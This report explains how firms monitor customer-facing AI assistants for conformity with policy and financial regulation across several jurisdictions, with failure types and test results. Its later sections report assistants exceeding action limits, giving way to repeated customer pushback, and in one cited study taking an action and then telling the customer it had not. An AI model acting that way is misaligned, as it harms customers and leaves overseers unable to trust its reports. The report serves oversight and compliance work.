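# Monitoring customer-facing AI for conformity with firm policy and regulatory duties

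## What is monitored, and against which standards

Many firms now use AI systems to answer their customers. These systems may explain a fee, record a complaint or change a payment date, and the firm remains responsible for what they say and do. Vendors sell them as chatbots, virtual agents or copilots. In this report, "assistant" means any customer-facing AI system. Most assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text.

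Monitoring an assistant for conformity means checking, while it serves real customers, whether its answers and actions match what the firm's rules and the law require. A mismatch is called a divergence. This differs from monitoring for crashes, slow replies or rising costs, because an assistant can have none of these problems and still tell customers the wrong thing. Most of the evidence comes from financial firms, because they have the most developed duties in this area and are the most closely supervised.

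### How widely firms use assistants

Survey figures for how common assistants are vary, largely because the questions differ. The highest figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 352 financial firms worldwide that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 74% had AI-powered customer support at pilot stage or beyond, with 27% having fully deployed it and 46% still piloting or developing it. The overall share was 82% among fintechs, the younger technology-led firms, and 67% among traditional institutions. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own AI use, and those keenest on AI were probably the most likely to reply.

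British figures are lower. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, reports the fourth survey of the sector by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news account of the results, 196 firms took part and 86% of them used AI in some form. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out steps of a task as well as produce text. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% expected to let agents take actions as sensitive as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

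The two surveys differ less than it appears from their figures of 74% globally and 16% in Britain. The global figure may be higher because "customer support" can include software that drafts replies for human staff. Some British firms may also have left out simple question-and-answer chatbots because they didn't consider them agents. Probably about a sixth to a quarter of the responding firms had an assistant in full service, and many more were trying one out.

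Use of customer-facing AI has grown from a low base. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports on a June 2024 workshop for finance and technology experts held by the European Union's securities regulator, the Alan Turing Institute and the Institut Louis Bachelier. Three of 20 respondents said their organisations used language models for public communication and customer engagement, the lowest share of the four areas discussed, and 14 expected to start within two years. By the end of 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to trial agents with retail customers, after using AI mainly in the back office, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications involved AI, up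 from 31% in 2025, and that 64% of all proposals had a retail element.

### The parts of an assistant

In this invented example, a bank has an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month. One customer writes that they have lost their job and asks what happens if they miss a loan payment. The bank's policy requires the assistant to mention support options, such as a payment pause or a period of reduced payments, and to offer a hand-off, which is a transfer to a human.

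The bank's software places a system prompt before the customer's message and sends both to the language model. The system prompt contains the bank's standing instructions, which set the tone, rule out certain topics and, in this case, state the policy on customers in difficulty. The model processes the system prompt as more text to continue from. An instruction there makes a compliant answer much more likely, but does not guarantee one the way a rule in ordinary program code can.

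The next step is retrieval. A general-purpose model has no reliable information about this bank's loans, so the bank splits its product terms, fee tables and help pages into short passages and indexes them. Software searches the index for passages close in meaning to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. If the search returns last year's fee table, the answer may well be clear and courteous but give the wrong figure.

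Many assistants also have tools, which are functions in the firm's own systems that the model can call by producing a request in a fixed format. The request might be to look up a loan or move a payment to the 28th, and the bank's software then carries it out. Tools make errors more serious, because an error can alter a customer's account as well as misinform the customer.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) adds several less visible parts, including the processing of an answer after the model writes it, the logs, and the route by which a conversation reaches a human. This position paper draws on the team's experience of validating such systems for financial institutions. Its main point is that a fault in any one component can produce an unsafe answer even when the model is strong. A bank therefore learns rather little about the assistant by checking only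 the model.

The same point affects what the bank needs to review. A reviewer who sees only the customer's message and the final reply has what Payzun and colleagues call black-box evidence. Grey-box evidence adds some of the intermediate steps, such as the retrieved passages or a summary of the tool calls, and white-box evidence is the full trace of every step. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that their payment date is now the 28th, but the request to the loan system failed. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, and only the trace shows that the payment is still due on the 1st.

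### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single different choice early on can change the rest of the reply. If the bank's model, after explaining the late fee, has a 97% probability of continuing to the support options and a 3% probability of closing politely, about three in a hundred customers who reach that point will not be told about support, even with no fault in the system prompt and no change to the software.

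Engineers can reduce this variation by making the software always choose the most probable token. The system is still not fully repeatable, because tiny numerical differences in how busy servers process a request can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. This setting also does not address the larger source of variation, which is that customers with the same problem seldom type the same words. One writes "I've been made redundant and can't pay in March", while another asks only what the late fee is and mentions the job two messages later. Different wording retrieves different passages, and the earlier turns of a conversation affect the later ones.

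The parts also change. The bank edits a help page, someone adjusts the system prompt, or the supplier replaces the model. Payzun and colleagues warn that a newer model may score better on standard tests yet differ in when it refuses a request, how reliably it uses tools and how sensitive it is to phrasing.

One good answer to the job-loss question is thus weak evidence about the next one, so the bank needs to know how often the assistant gets the question wrong.

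### Three standards

"Wrong" can mean three things, and a firm that does not keep them apart will measure one and believe it has measured the others.

Firm policy is the written rules and stated values that a firm wants its staff and systems to follow with customers. It is the easiest standard to check because a reviewer can often tell from the transcript whether a reply complied, for example by mentioning the support options. Regulation sets legal requirements to protect customers' interests, through the general law of negligence and conduct rules such as the UK's Consumer Duty, which the law firm Linklaters describes as requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Applying these requirements usually takes judgement about what was reasonable. The third standard is whether the customer ended up well served. Most of the evidence for that appears after the conversation, in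 missed payments, fees, repeat calls and complaints.

An assistant can comply fully with firm policy and still breach regulation. Suppose a bank's policy requires its assistant to make customers three separate offers to stay before explaining how to close a savings account. If the assistant does this every time, it will get a perfect score in an audit against policy. But the Consumer Duty forbids unreasonable barriers to leaving a product, so the policy is at fault, and following it more consistently obstructs more customers.

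In the job-loss case, the assistant's replies comply with the policy, but the customer still has a bad outcome. The assistant explains the late fee, lists the support options and offers to transfer the customer to a human. The customer accepts, but the queue is fifty minutes long, so they give up, assume that nothing can be done before payday and miss the payment. They end up with a fee and a mark on their credit file that a payment pause might have prevented.

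The assistant can breach regulation and, by luck, cause no harm. For example, it tells another customer that a missed loan payment never affects a credit record. That is false, and a regulated firm may not mislead its customers in this way. This customer borrows from a sister, pays on time and never finds out. With no loss and no complaint, a bank that monitored only outcomes would miss the breach, and the next customer to get the same answer may rely on it.

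The standards overlap. The Consumer Duty is written in terms of outcomes, which brings regulation closer to the customer's experience than a rule about wording would. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes but not to guarantee each one, since a customer whom the bank has treated properly may still fail to find work and default. A single bad answer can also breach every standard at once. Bagattini and colleagues list, among the potential harms of language models in finance, inconsistent service, distress and hardship for clients who receive misleading guidance, and lawsuits and fines for the firm.

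### Counting violations and judging the checks

A violation is a conversation that breaks a requirement stated in policy or regulation. A reply that omits both the support options and the hand-off therefore counts as one violation. The violation rate is the share of conversations that are violations, so 1,000 violations among the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations give a rate of 1%. The customer who gave up in the queue had a bad outcome without a violation, so firms need outcome data as well as violation counts.

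Nobody can closely read 100,000 conversations every month, so firms rely on software rules, human reviewers or other language models to check transcripts. All of these make two kinds of mistakes.

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a check flags. If it flags 900 of the bank's 1,000 violations, its sensitivity is 90%.

Specificity is the share of clean conversations that a check passes. If it passes 94,050 of the 99,000 clean ones, its specificity is 95%.

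The check missed 100 violations and wrongly flagged 4,950 clean conversations, so more than five in six of its flags were false alarms.

### Testing before launch and monitoring after it

Before launch, a firm can put questions to the assistant and compare its replies with the ones the firm wants. This testing has advantages over later checks because the testers know the right answers in advance, they can try dangerous cases on purpose, and no customer is harmed when the assistant fails. Even extensive testing, however, does not make monitoring unnecessary.

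Launch tests can miss rare violations. Suppose the assistant commits a violation in one conversation in every thousand. A launch test of 500 realistic conversations has about a 61% chance of finding none, in which case the bank would go live unaware of around 100 violations a month. A larger test would be more likely to find violations, but it would have to be very large to find the rarest, which may also be the most serious. Payzun and colleagues advise firms to report worst cases and results by category because average scores can hide severe, infrequent errors.

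A bigger test would also miss the cases its writers didn't think of. They might include a customer who says plainly that they have lost their job, but not one who mentions it in passing halfway through a question about fees. Public benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, resemble the bank's business even less, since they contain none of its products, documents or local terms. Payzun and colleagues regard them as sampling instruments, useful for choosing a model but insufficient for approving a system.

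The harder problem is that conditions change after launch, which no amount of testing beforehand can solve. A test result covers only the assistant as it was that day and the questions it was asked. Customers' questions may later change, for example if a large local employer closes and questions about job loss triple. Documents, prompts and suppliers' models change as well. The firm can retest before making its own changes, and Payzun and colleagues want every migration to a new model, prompt or search component to trigger fresh tests against known failures and high-risk scenarios. But the firm can find changes in what customers ask, or changes a supplier makes without notice, only by looking at live conversations.

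Monitoring, by contrast, usually reveals a violation only after a customer has received the bad answer. A firm needs testing to keep foreseeable failures away from customers and monitoring to find the others. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported any ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

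## The legal duties that require monitoring

A UK bank has to monitor its assistant because general duties apply to whatever answers its customers, whether that is a program, a person in a call centre or a printed leaflet. UK financial regulation has no rule specifically about assistants. The most important of the general duties is the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has covered products on sale and since July 2024 has also covered older, closed products. It is set out in Principles for Businesses (PRIN), a part of the FCA's rulebook.

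### How the Consumer Duty is built

The rules start with a one-sentence principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Under this principle, three cross-cutting obligations apply to everything the firm does for those customers, and four outcomes cover particular parts of the relationship. A firm must do what a prudent firm in the same business would do, given what it should know about its customers.

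The first cross-cutting obligation is to act in good faith, which the FCA defines as honest, fair and open dealing that is consistent with customers' reasonable expectations. Payment pauses cost the bank interest, so it might write its system prompt to have the assistant mention them only to customers who ask for one by name. The bank would then be dealing unfairly with the customer who has lost their job, even if every reply were accurate.

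The bank must also avoid causing foreseeable harm. Suppose the assistant leaves out the support options in three of every hundred such conversations. At launch, the bank might argue that it couldn't have predicted this. Once a reviewer has found the pattern, the harm is foreseeable, and each further month without a correction is harder to defend. Failing to monitor is also a poor defence, because a prudent firm would have checked the conversations.

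The third obligation is to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. This customer wants to get through a few months without pay and keep a clean credit record. An assistant that gives only the correct late fee answers the question but does little to help the customer do either.

Two of the four outcomes concern the loan more than the conversation. The products and services outcome requires the bank to design the loan for an identified group of customers and check that it suits them. A loan aimed at people with irregular incomes needs a workable way to deal with missed wages, which the assistant may provide. The price and value outcome requires a reasonable relationship between what customers pay and what they get. Late fees are part of the price, so an assistant that regularly lets customers incur avoidable fees makes the loan worse value.

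The consumer understanding outcome applies directly to what the assistant writes. Customers must be likely to understand the communications they receive, and those communications must equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. A reply that lists six forms of forbearance in legal language might satisfy the bank's policy but fail this test. The rules also require firms to test communications where appropriate before using them. A bank can test a leaflet on a few dozen people before printing a million copies, but its assistant writes a new text for every customer, so much of the checking has to happen after the text is sent.

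The consumer support outcome prohibits unreasonable barriers to getting help as well as to leaving a product. The bank's staffing was the barrier for the customer who gave up in the hand-off queue, so the bank may have breached the Duty.

The FCA's consumer credit rules also require lenders to treat customers in or approaching arrears with forbearance and due consideration, so the job-loss conversation falls under a specific rule as well as the general ones. The Consumer Duty doesn't apply outside finance, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 still bans firms such as airlines and shops from misleading customers. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking this ban, without first going to court.

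### The rule on monitoring outcomes

PRIN 2A.9 turns these expectations into an explicit duty to monitor. A firm must regularly monitor the outcomes that customers get from its products, communications and support. The monitoring must be good enough to identify whether customers are getting poor outcomes and whether one group is doing worse than another. The firm must take appropriate action on any problem it finds. At least once a year, its board must consider a report on the results and agree on what to do about them.

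For the bank with 100,000 conversations a month, this means finding the customers who told the assistant they had lost their job and tracking what happened to them. The bank might compare how often they got a payment pause with how often customers who phoned got one. It might also check whether customers who write in poor English, or who mention an illness, got a pause less often than the rest. If they did, the bank has to find out whether the cause was the assistant, the queue or something else.

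The rule does not set a sample size, review interval or maximum violation rate, and it does not mention transcripts. The FCA expects monitoring to be proportionate to the firm. In its July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring, it accepted that smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

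If an assistant handles a large share of a bank's contacts, the bank's case for monitoring only arrears and complaints, without reading any conversations, seems weak. The list of things to monitor includes communications, and the bank could seldom tell from arrears figures whether an omission in the assistant's replies had contributed to missed payments. Arrears also rise weeks after the bad answers that helped to cause them, and the assistant may give thousands more in the meantime.

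Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty itself. The FCA enforces the Duty, and customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### The personal accountability of senior managers

A bank's shareholders bear the cost of its fines, but the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) adds consequences for individuals. The regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for.

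The FCA can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of a person in that position to prevent or stop the breach. Sanctions include fines and bans from working in such roles. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and to oversee any work they delegate.

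In the running example, a violation alone does not put the head of retail lending in breach. Much depends on what that manager did in the months before it. A manager who received regular violation figures, questioned an increase and paid for a correction has a good answer to the third part of the test, even if the correction came too late for some customers, whereas one who never asked for figures has almost no answer. Monitoring records are therefore evidence for the individual as well as the firm.

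The manager also cannot pass the responsibility to a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB adequately supervised the company doing the work. A bank that buys its assistant from a supplier is in a similar position, although this case did not involve a language model.

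Deciding who is responsible for an assistant is difficult because the regime has no senior manager role for AI. The head of operations may run the software, the head of lending may own the policy on customers in difficulty, and the head of compliance may run the checks. If their statements of responsibility don't mention the assistant, each can plausibly assume that another is watching the violation rate. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that both the regime and the Consumer Duty will remain unchanged after the FCA's 2026 review of AI in retail finance, though with clarification of how they apply to autonomous systems.

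### What the FCA said in October and November 2026

The FCA provided some clarification on 19 October, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI systems with the FCA's support.

*FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins analysis carried by LawFuel, identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption). All three apply to the bank's assistant. The customer who has lost a job may well be vulnerable, someone has to be accountable for the assistant's replies, and thousands of customers may have no other way to get help if the supplier's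 model stops working the day before payments are due.

*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's concern that firms may depend too heavily on the companies that provide their AI. In practice, this means a bank can't use a supplier's test results in place of its own monitoring evidence.

Latham & Watkins expect closer supervision of AI to follow. They advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready of how they meet its expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers go further, warning of supervisory and enforcement action over failings the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms. That is a prediction by people who advise firms on such action, and an example of poor practice is not a finding that a firm broke a rule.

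The second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. Its audience includes technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

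The FCA confirmed that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system, whether they built it or bought it. It expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls those risks need, both in real time and under stress. Real-time controls matter when an assistant can use tools. A bank that reviews a sample of conversations at the end of each month may find a misleading sentence early enough to correct it, but it will find a wrongly moved payment date only after the payment has failed. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing requirements cover governance, the monitoring of customer outcomes and remedial action.

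The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models produce, and to support those disclaimers with operational safeguards. On this view, a warning under the chat window that answers may be wrong would not excuse a bank that had done nothing to find the wrong answers.

Firms must also prepare for customers who send an agent of their own. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. Customers' agents also complicate monitoring. If software writes on behalf of the customer who has lost a job, it may ask only about the late fee and not mention the job loss, so the bank's assistant would not receive the cue that should trigger the support options.

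A technology company's legal duties to monitor its AI depend largely on whether it needs FCA authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". A budgeting app that only displays balances may need no permission, but it may need permission once it starts arranging loans. Business Quarter notes that companies may have to repeat the assessment as they add functions. The Consumer Duty does not apply to an unauthorised company, so its customers may get no outcomes monitoring until it becomes authorised.

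Neither document creates a rule, but a supervisor deciding whether a firm has breached the Consumer Duty may well ask why the firm ignored a published example of poor practice.

### Duties in other countries

The United States, the European Union, Singapore and Australia all hold firms responsible for what their assistants tell customers. They differ in how far the binding law requires a firm to look for errors.

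| Jurisdiction | Binding | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Consumer Duty; SM&CR; consumer credit rules | FCA papers of October and November 2026 |
| US | FINRA rules 3110 and 2210, for brokers; federal and state bans on deceptive practices | FINRA notices; banking agencies' model-risk guidance |
| EU | Disclosure of AI, since August 2026; access to a human for financial services sold at a distance, since June 2026; high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Supervisors' statements on AI |
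| Singapore | Financial advice and fair trading statutes | Fair dealing guidelines; AI principles; proposed AI risk guidelines |
| Australia | Licensees' duty of fairness; ban on misleading conduct; hardship rules; executive accountability | Securities regulator's reports; voluntary AI guidance |

**United States.** The most specific monitoring duty in any of these places predates language models. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of securities brokers overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires its members to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, including written procedures for reviewing correspondence with the public. Rule 2210 requires their communications to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading claims. FINRA told its members in 2024 that these rules apply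 to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

How a broker must check its assistant depends partly on how many people receive the same text. Under rule 2210, a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before use. A message to fewer people is correspondence, which the firm may review afterwards, with more attention to the riskier material. A fixed answer that an assistant gives to everyone who asks about a fund would usually need approval in advance. An answer the model composes for one investor looks more like correspondence. No supervisor could approve it beforehand in any case, so the firm has to rely mainly on reviewing finished conversations.

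These rules cover brokers. For people borrowing from an American bank, the main general protection is the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, along with similar state laws. The ban is narrower than the Consumer Duty. The false statement that a missed payment never affects a credit record would probably be deceptive. Failing to mention a payment pause is harder to challenge, because an omission is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. The ban doesn't include a general duty to monitor outcomes, but a bank that doesn't check can't know whether it is complying.

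The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2023 report that banks risk breaking the law when chatbots give wrong information or fail to recognise that a customer is asserting a legal right. The bureau has cut back its supervision and enforcement since 2025, which leaves more of the work to the states. Under Utah law, a business cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the statement at issue.

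American banks also used to follow 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on faulty models. It called for independent validation and continuing monitoring, and many banks applied it to AI. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank may still apply the same practices to its assistant, but the current guidance does not call for this.

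**European Union.** The EU is the only one of the five with a general AI statute, the AI Act, but the Act's monitoring duties don't apply to most customer service assistants. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system is classed as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose. In finance, the list of high-risk purposes covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include explaining a late fee or recording a complaint.

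The same assistant could become high-risk if the bank expanded its role. Judging whether a customer could afford a new loan would count as assessing creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list. Inferring distress from a caller's tone would probably count as emotion recognition, which is also on the list. A bank might add that feature to a voice assistant to find vulnerable customers.

Under the Act, a firm that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules already in EU financial law. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for the uses described here.

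Ordinary assistants are now subject to a disclosure duty. Since August 2026, a company that provides an AI system for talking to people has had to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A bank that has an assistant built and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider. Compliance is easy to check, but it does not show whether the assistant's answers are right.

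A less well-known EU directive may matter more to customers. Since June 2026, it has given consumers buying financial services at a distance the right to reach a human when the firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract is concluded and, in justified cases, afterwards. Firms therefore have a legal reason to monitor whether customers who ask for a human reach one.

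**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore relies largely on guidelines, which do not have the force of law, although how well a firm follows them can affect the authority's assessment of it. Its fair dealing guidelines resemble the Consumer Duty in form. They make the board and senior management responsible for delivering listed outcomes, including clear and timely information and prompt handling of complaints. In 2018 the authority added principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for the use of AI.

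In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management, covering generative AI and agents, that address monitoring more directly. Firms would have to list their AI systems, rate how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life, including monitoring after launch. The binding rules are general statutes that prohibit misleading customers and require financial advisers to have a reasonable basis for their recommendations.

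**Australia.** Holders of a financial services licence must do everything necessary to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and a separate law bans misleading or deceptive conduct. The Financial Accountability Regime makes named executives accountable, much as the British regime does. In late 2025, the government decided to rely on existing laws instead of the mandatory AI safeguards it had proposed.

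Australian credit law treats the running example more strictly than any of the others. A borrower who tells the lender, orally or in writing, that they can't meet their repayments has given a hardship notice, and the lender has a fixed time to respond, normally 21 days. The notice needs no form or special wording, so a customer who types "I've lost my job and can't pay in March" into a chat window may have given one. If the assistant replies but doesn't pass the message on, the lender will miss a deadline it didn't know about. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered National Australia Bank and a subsidiary to pay A$15.5 million for failing to respond in time to 345 hardship applications. An assistant that overlooked such messages would cause the same breach, perhaps faster, although no assistant was involved in that case.

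The Australian Securities and Investments Commission reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 licensees in 2024. Nearly half of the licensees had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, so their staff would have had no written standard for monitoring either.

### Whether general duties are enough

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, addressed these questions in a report on AI in finance. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened while consumers were exposed to harm. It wanted comprehensive, practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year, not a new AI rulebook. The guidance would cover how the existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain about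 AI systems that could cause harm.

BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice* reports that the FCA had already told the committee it would remain technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. In June the FCA repeated the point in a blog post quoted by FOW (2026): "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI". There is a reasonable case for this approach. A customer who loses money through a wrong answer is harmed equally whether a human or an AI gave it, so there is little reason for the standard to differ. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would not have covered assistants that can make changes to customers' accounts. Detailed rules can also encourage firms to comply only with the wording, which is a poor way to supervise systems whose failures are hard to list in advance.

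A firm may learn what a general duty required only after something has gone wrong. Latham & Watkins observe that firms welcomed the regulator's position but struggled to apply the existing framework to new and untested uses. The uncertainty affects senior managers most, because they are legally judged on whether they took reasonable steps, and no decided case has established what those are for an assistant that gives a bad answer three times in a hundred. A cautious bank may decide not to launch an assistant that would have helped its customers, while a less cautious one may launch without knowing whether it has met its duties.

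The FCA's middle course is to give examples of good and poor practice, an approach on which industry was divided beforehand. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response from a body representing the sector, reports that some members saw value in illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted any further clarification to be based on clearly defined, evidenced problems.

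This caution reflects a fear that examples will come to be treated as rules. Suppose the FCA praised a large bank for reviewing 2% of its assistant's conversations by hand. Compliance officers at other firms would probably adopt the figure because it was the safest one to defend, consultants would add it to their checklists, and supervisors would begin asking firms that did otherwise to explain why. Within a few years 2% would be a requirement in practice, although nobody had consulted on it or asked whether it suited a credit union with 300 conversations a month.

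After the paper appeared, David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, made the opposite criticism, arguing that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Both objections can be right, because the more specific an example is, the more it tells a senior manager and the easier it is to copy without thinking.

Experience elsewhere suggests that the argument over AI-specific rules is partly misdirected. Under the EU's AI Act, most service assistants are subject to a duty of disclosure but no duty to check the answers. FINRA's rule on reviewing correspondence does not mention AI, yet it gives a broker a clearer instruction to examine what its assistant writes than anything in the Act. A rule helps a firm if it is specific about monitoring, even if it is neutral about technology. The Consumer Duty is only partly specific. It requires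 firms to monitor communications and compare groups of customers, but it leaves each firm to judge how much to check and what rate of failure is acceptable. Freshfields (2026), summarising the FCA's own review of AI in retail finance, reports that the present framework is a strong foundation that will come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act on behalf of firms and consumers. Until the FCA or a tribunal decides a case, a bank has to choose its own figures and be able to explain why a prudent firm would have chosen them.

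## How assistants depart from policy, and how often

A bank has to know what its assistant is likely to get wrong before it can decide what failure rate it could defend. Most departures from policy fall into one of seven types, though a single conversation may contain several.

| Departure | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or terms | The assistant offers a three-month payment pause when the bank allows two | The search found an old document or nothing relevant |
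| Forbidden action | It refunds £80 when its limit is £50 | The limit exists only as text in the prompt |
| Skipped step | It changes a phone number before checking the customer's identity | The instruction is one of many, or far back in a long conversation |
| Regulated advice | It tells a customer to move their savings into a particular fund | An instruction to be helpful conflicts with a ban on advice |
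| Misleading omission | It states the late fee and leaves out the payment pause | It answers only the literal question |
| Missed vulnerability | It answers "since my husband died I can't face the post" with steps for going paperless | The sign is indirect, and the customer asks for nothing |
| Giving way | It refuses a refund twice and grants it the third time | Training rewarded replies that please people |

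### Causes

A model can break a limit that exists only in its system prompt. If the prompt caps refunds at £50 but the payment software does not, the software will pay an £80 refund when the model requests it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 risky tasks each. The models violated policy in 95% of runs without the policy in the prompt and in 41% of runs with it. The researchers chose these tasks for their risk, so ordinary customers would not produce rates like these, but 41% is still high for a rule the model had in its input.

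A long manual may be left out of the prompt, so that the assistant has to search it for the right section. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured the effect in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. Huyut tested four medium-sized models, which a bank could run on its own computers, on 156 cases with five versions of the surrounding software, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The models handled every case of financial difficulty correctly when the whole manual was in the prompt, and 84% of those cases when they had to search for the policy. Across all the rules, the models violated policy in 17.1% of conversations where the search missed the relevant section, compared with 10.3% where it found one.

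A search tool can retrieve out-of-date documents because it usually ranks passages by how well they match the question, and last year's fee table matches as well as this year's.

Long conversations add to the risk because the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model processes, and models tend to use details in the middle of a long input less reliably. A customer who mentions losing a job in the second message and asks about a fee in the ninth may get an answer only about the fee. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the help page for the UK government's public services assistant, advises people to clear earlier messages before asking about something new because this makes answers more accurate. The effect can be small, though. When Huyut added eighty harmless entries of customer history to the input, violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%.

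Instructions can also conflict. A system prompt edited by several teams may tell the assistant to be as helpful as possible, never to give advice, to keep replies short and always to list the support options. When a customer asks which fund to pick, recommending one may seem the most helpful reply, but it would break the instruction not to give advice. It could also breach regulation, even if the fund were a sensible choice, because a UK firm needs permission to recommend an investment to a particular customer and must check that it suits them.

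Assistants learn to give way during training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement above correction. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It probably also contributes to assistants missing signs that a customer is vulnerable, because agreeing is the easiest way to please someone who types "it's fine, I'll manage".

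Huyut tested a mild form of this pressure by having the customer push back once after every correct refusal. In half the cases, the customer also threatened to move their accounts, and the system prompt said the bank judged the assistant on satisfaction and sales. The violation rate was 8.8% without the threat and targets and 9.7% with them, a small difference that could be chance. However, the rules were clear and the customers stopped after one more message, so the result is weak evidence about how assistants respond to a customer who asks ten times.

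Some violations come from counting errors. One of the simulated bank's rules let borrowers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models had to count the days themselves. They got only 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases right, whichever version of the software they used. Huyut had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models would probably count better. Ordinary code, run as a check before the action takes effect, would count the days correctly every time.

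In an exploratory analysis of the same conversations, the assistant took an action and then told the customer it had not in 26% of violations. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal.

### τ-bench and its successors

The usual method of testing for these failures comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024). One language model played an airline or retail customer and another played the assistant, which had a written policy to follow and tools for changing bookings or orders. A program then checked whether the firm's database had ended up in the correct state.

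The team also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If it succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For a bank, this is the chance that four customers with the same problem all get the right treatment.

Models have nearly solved one of the later versions, the telecoms part of τ²-bench, in which the customer also has tools and the assistant must guide them through fixing a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on it, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Airline scores are lower. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many suppliers, runs the airline tasks continuously, and GPT-5.1 led its *τ²-Bench* ranking with 80.0% on 20 November 2026.

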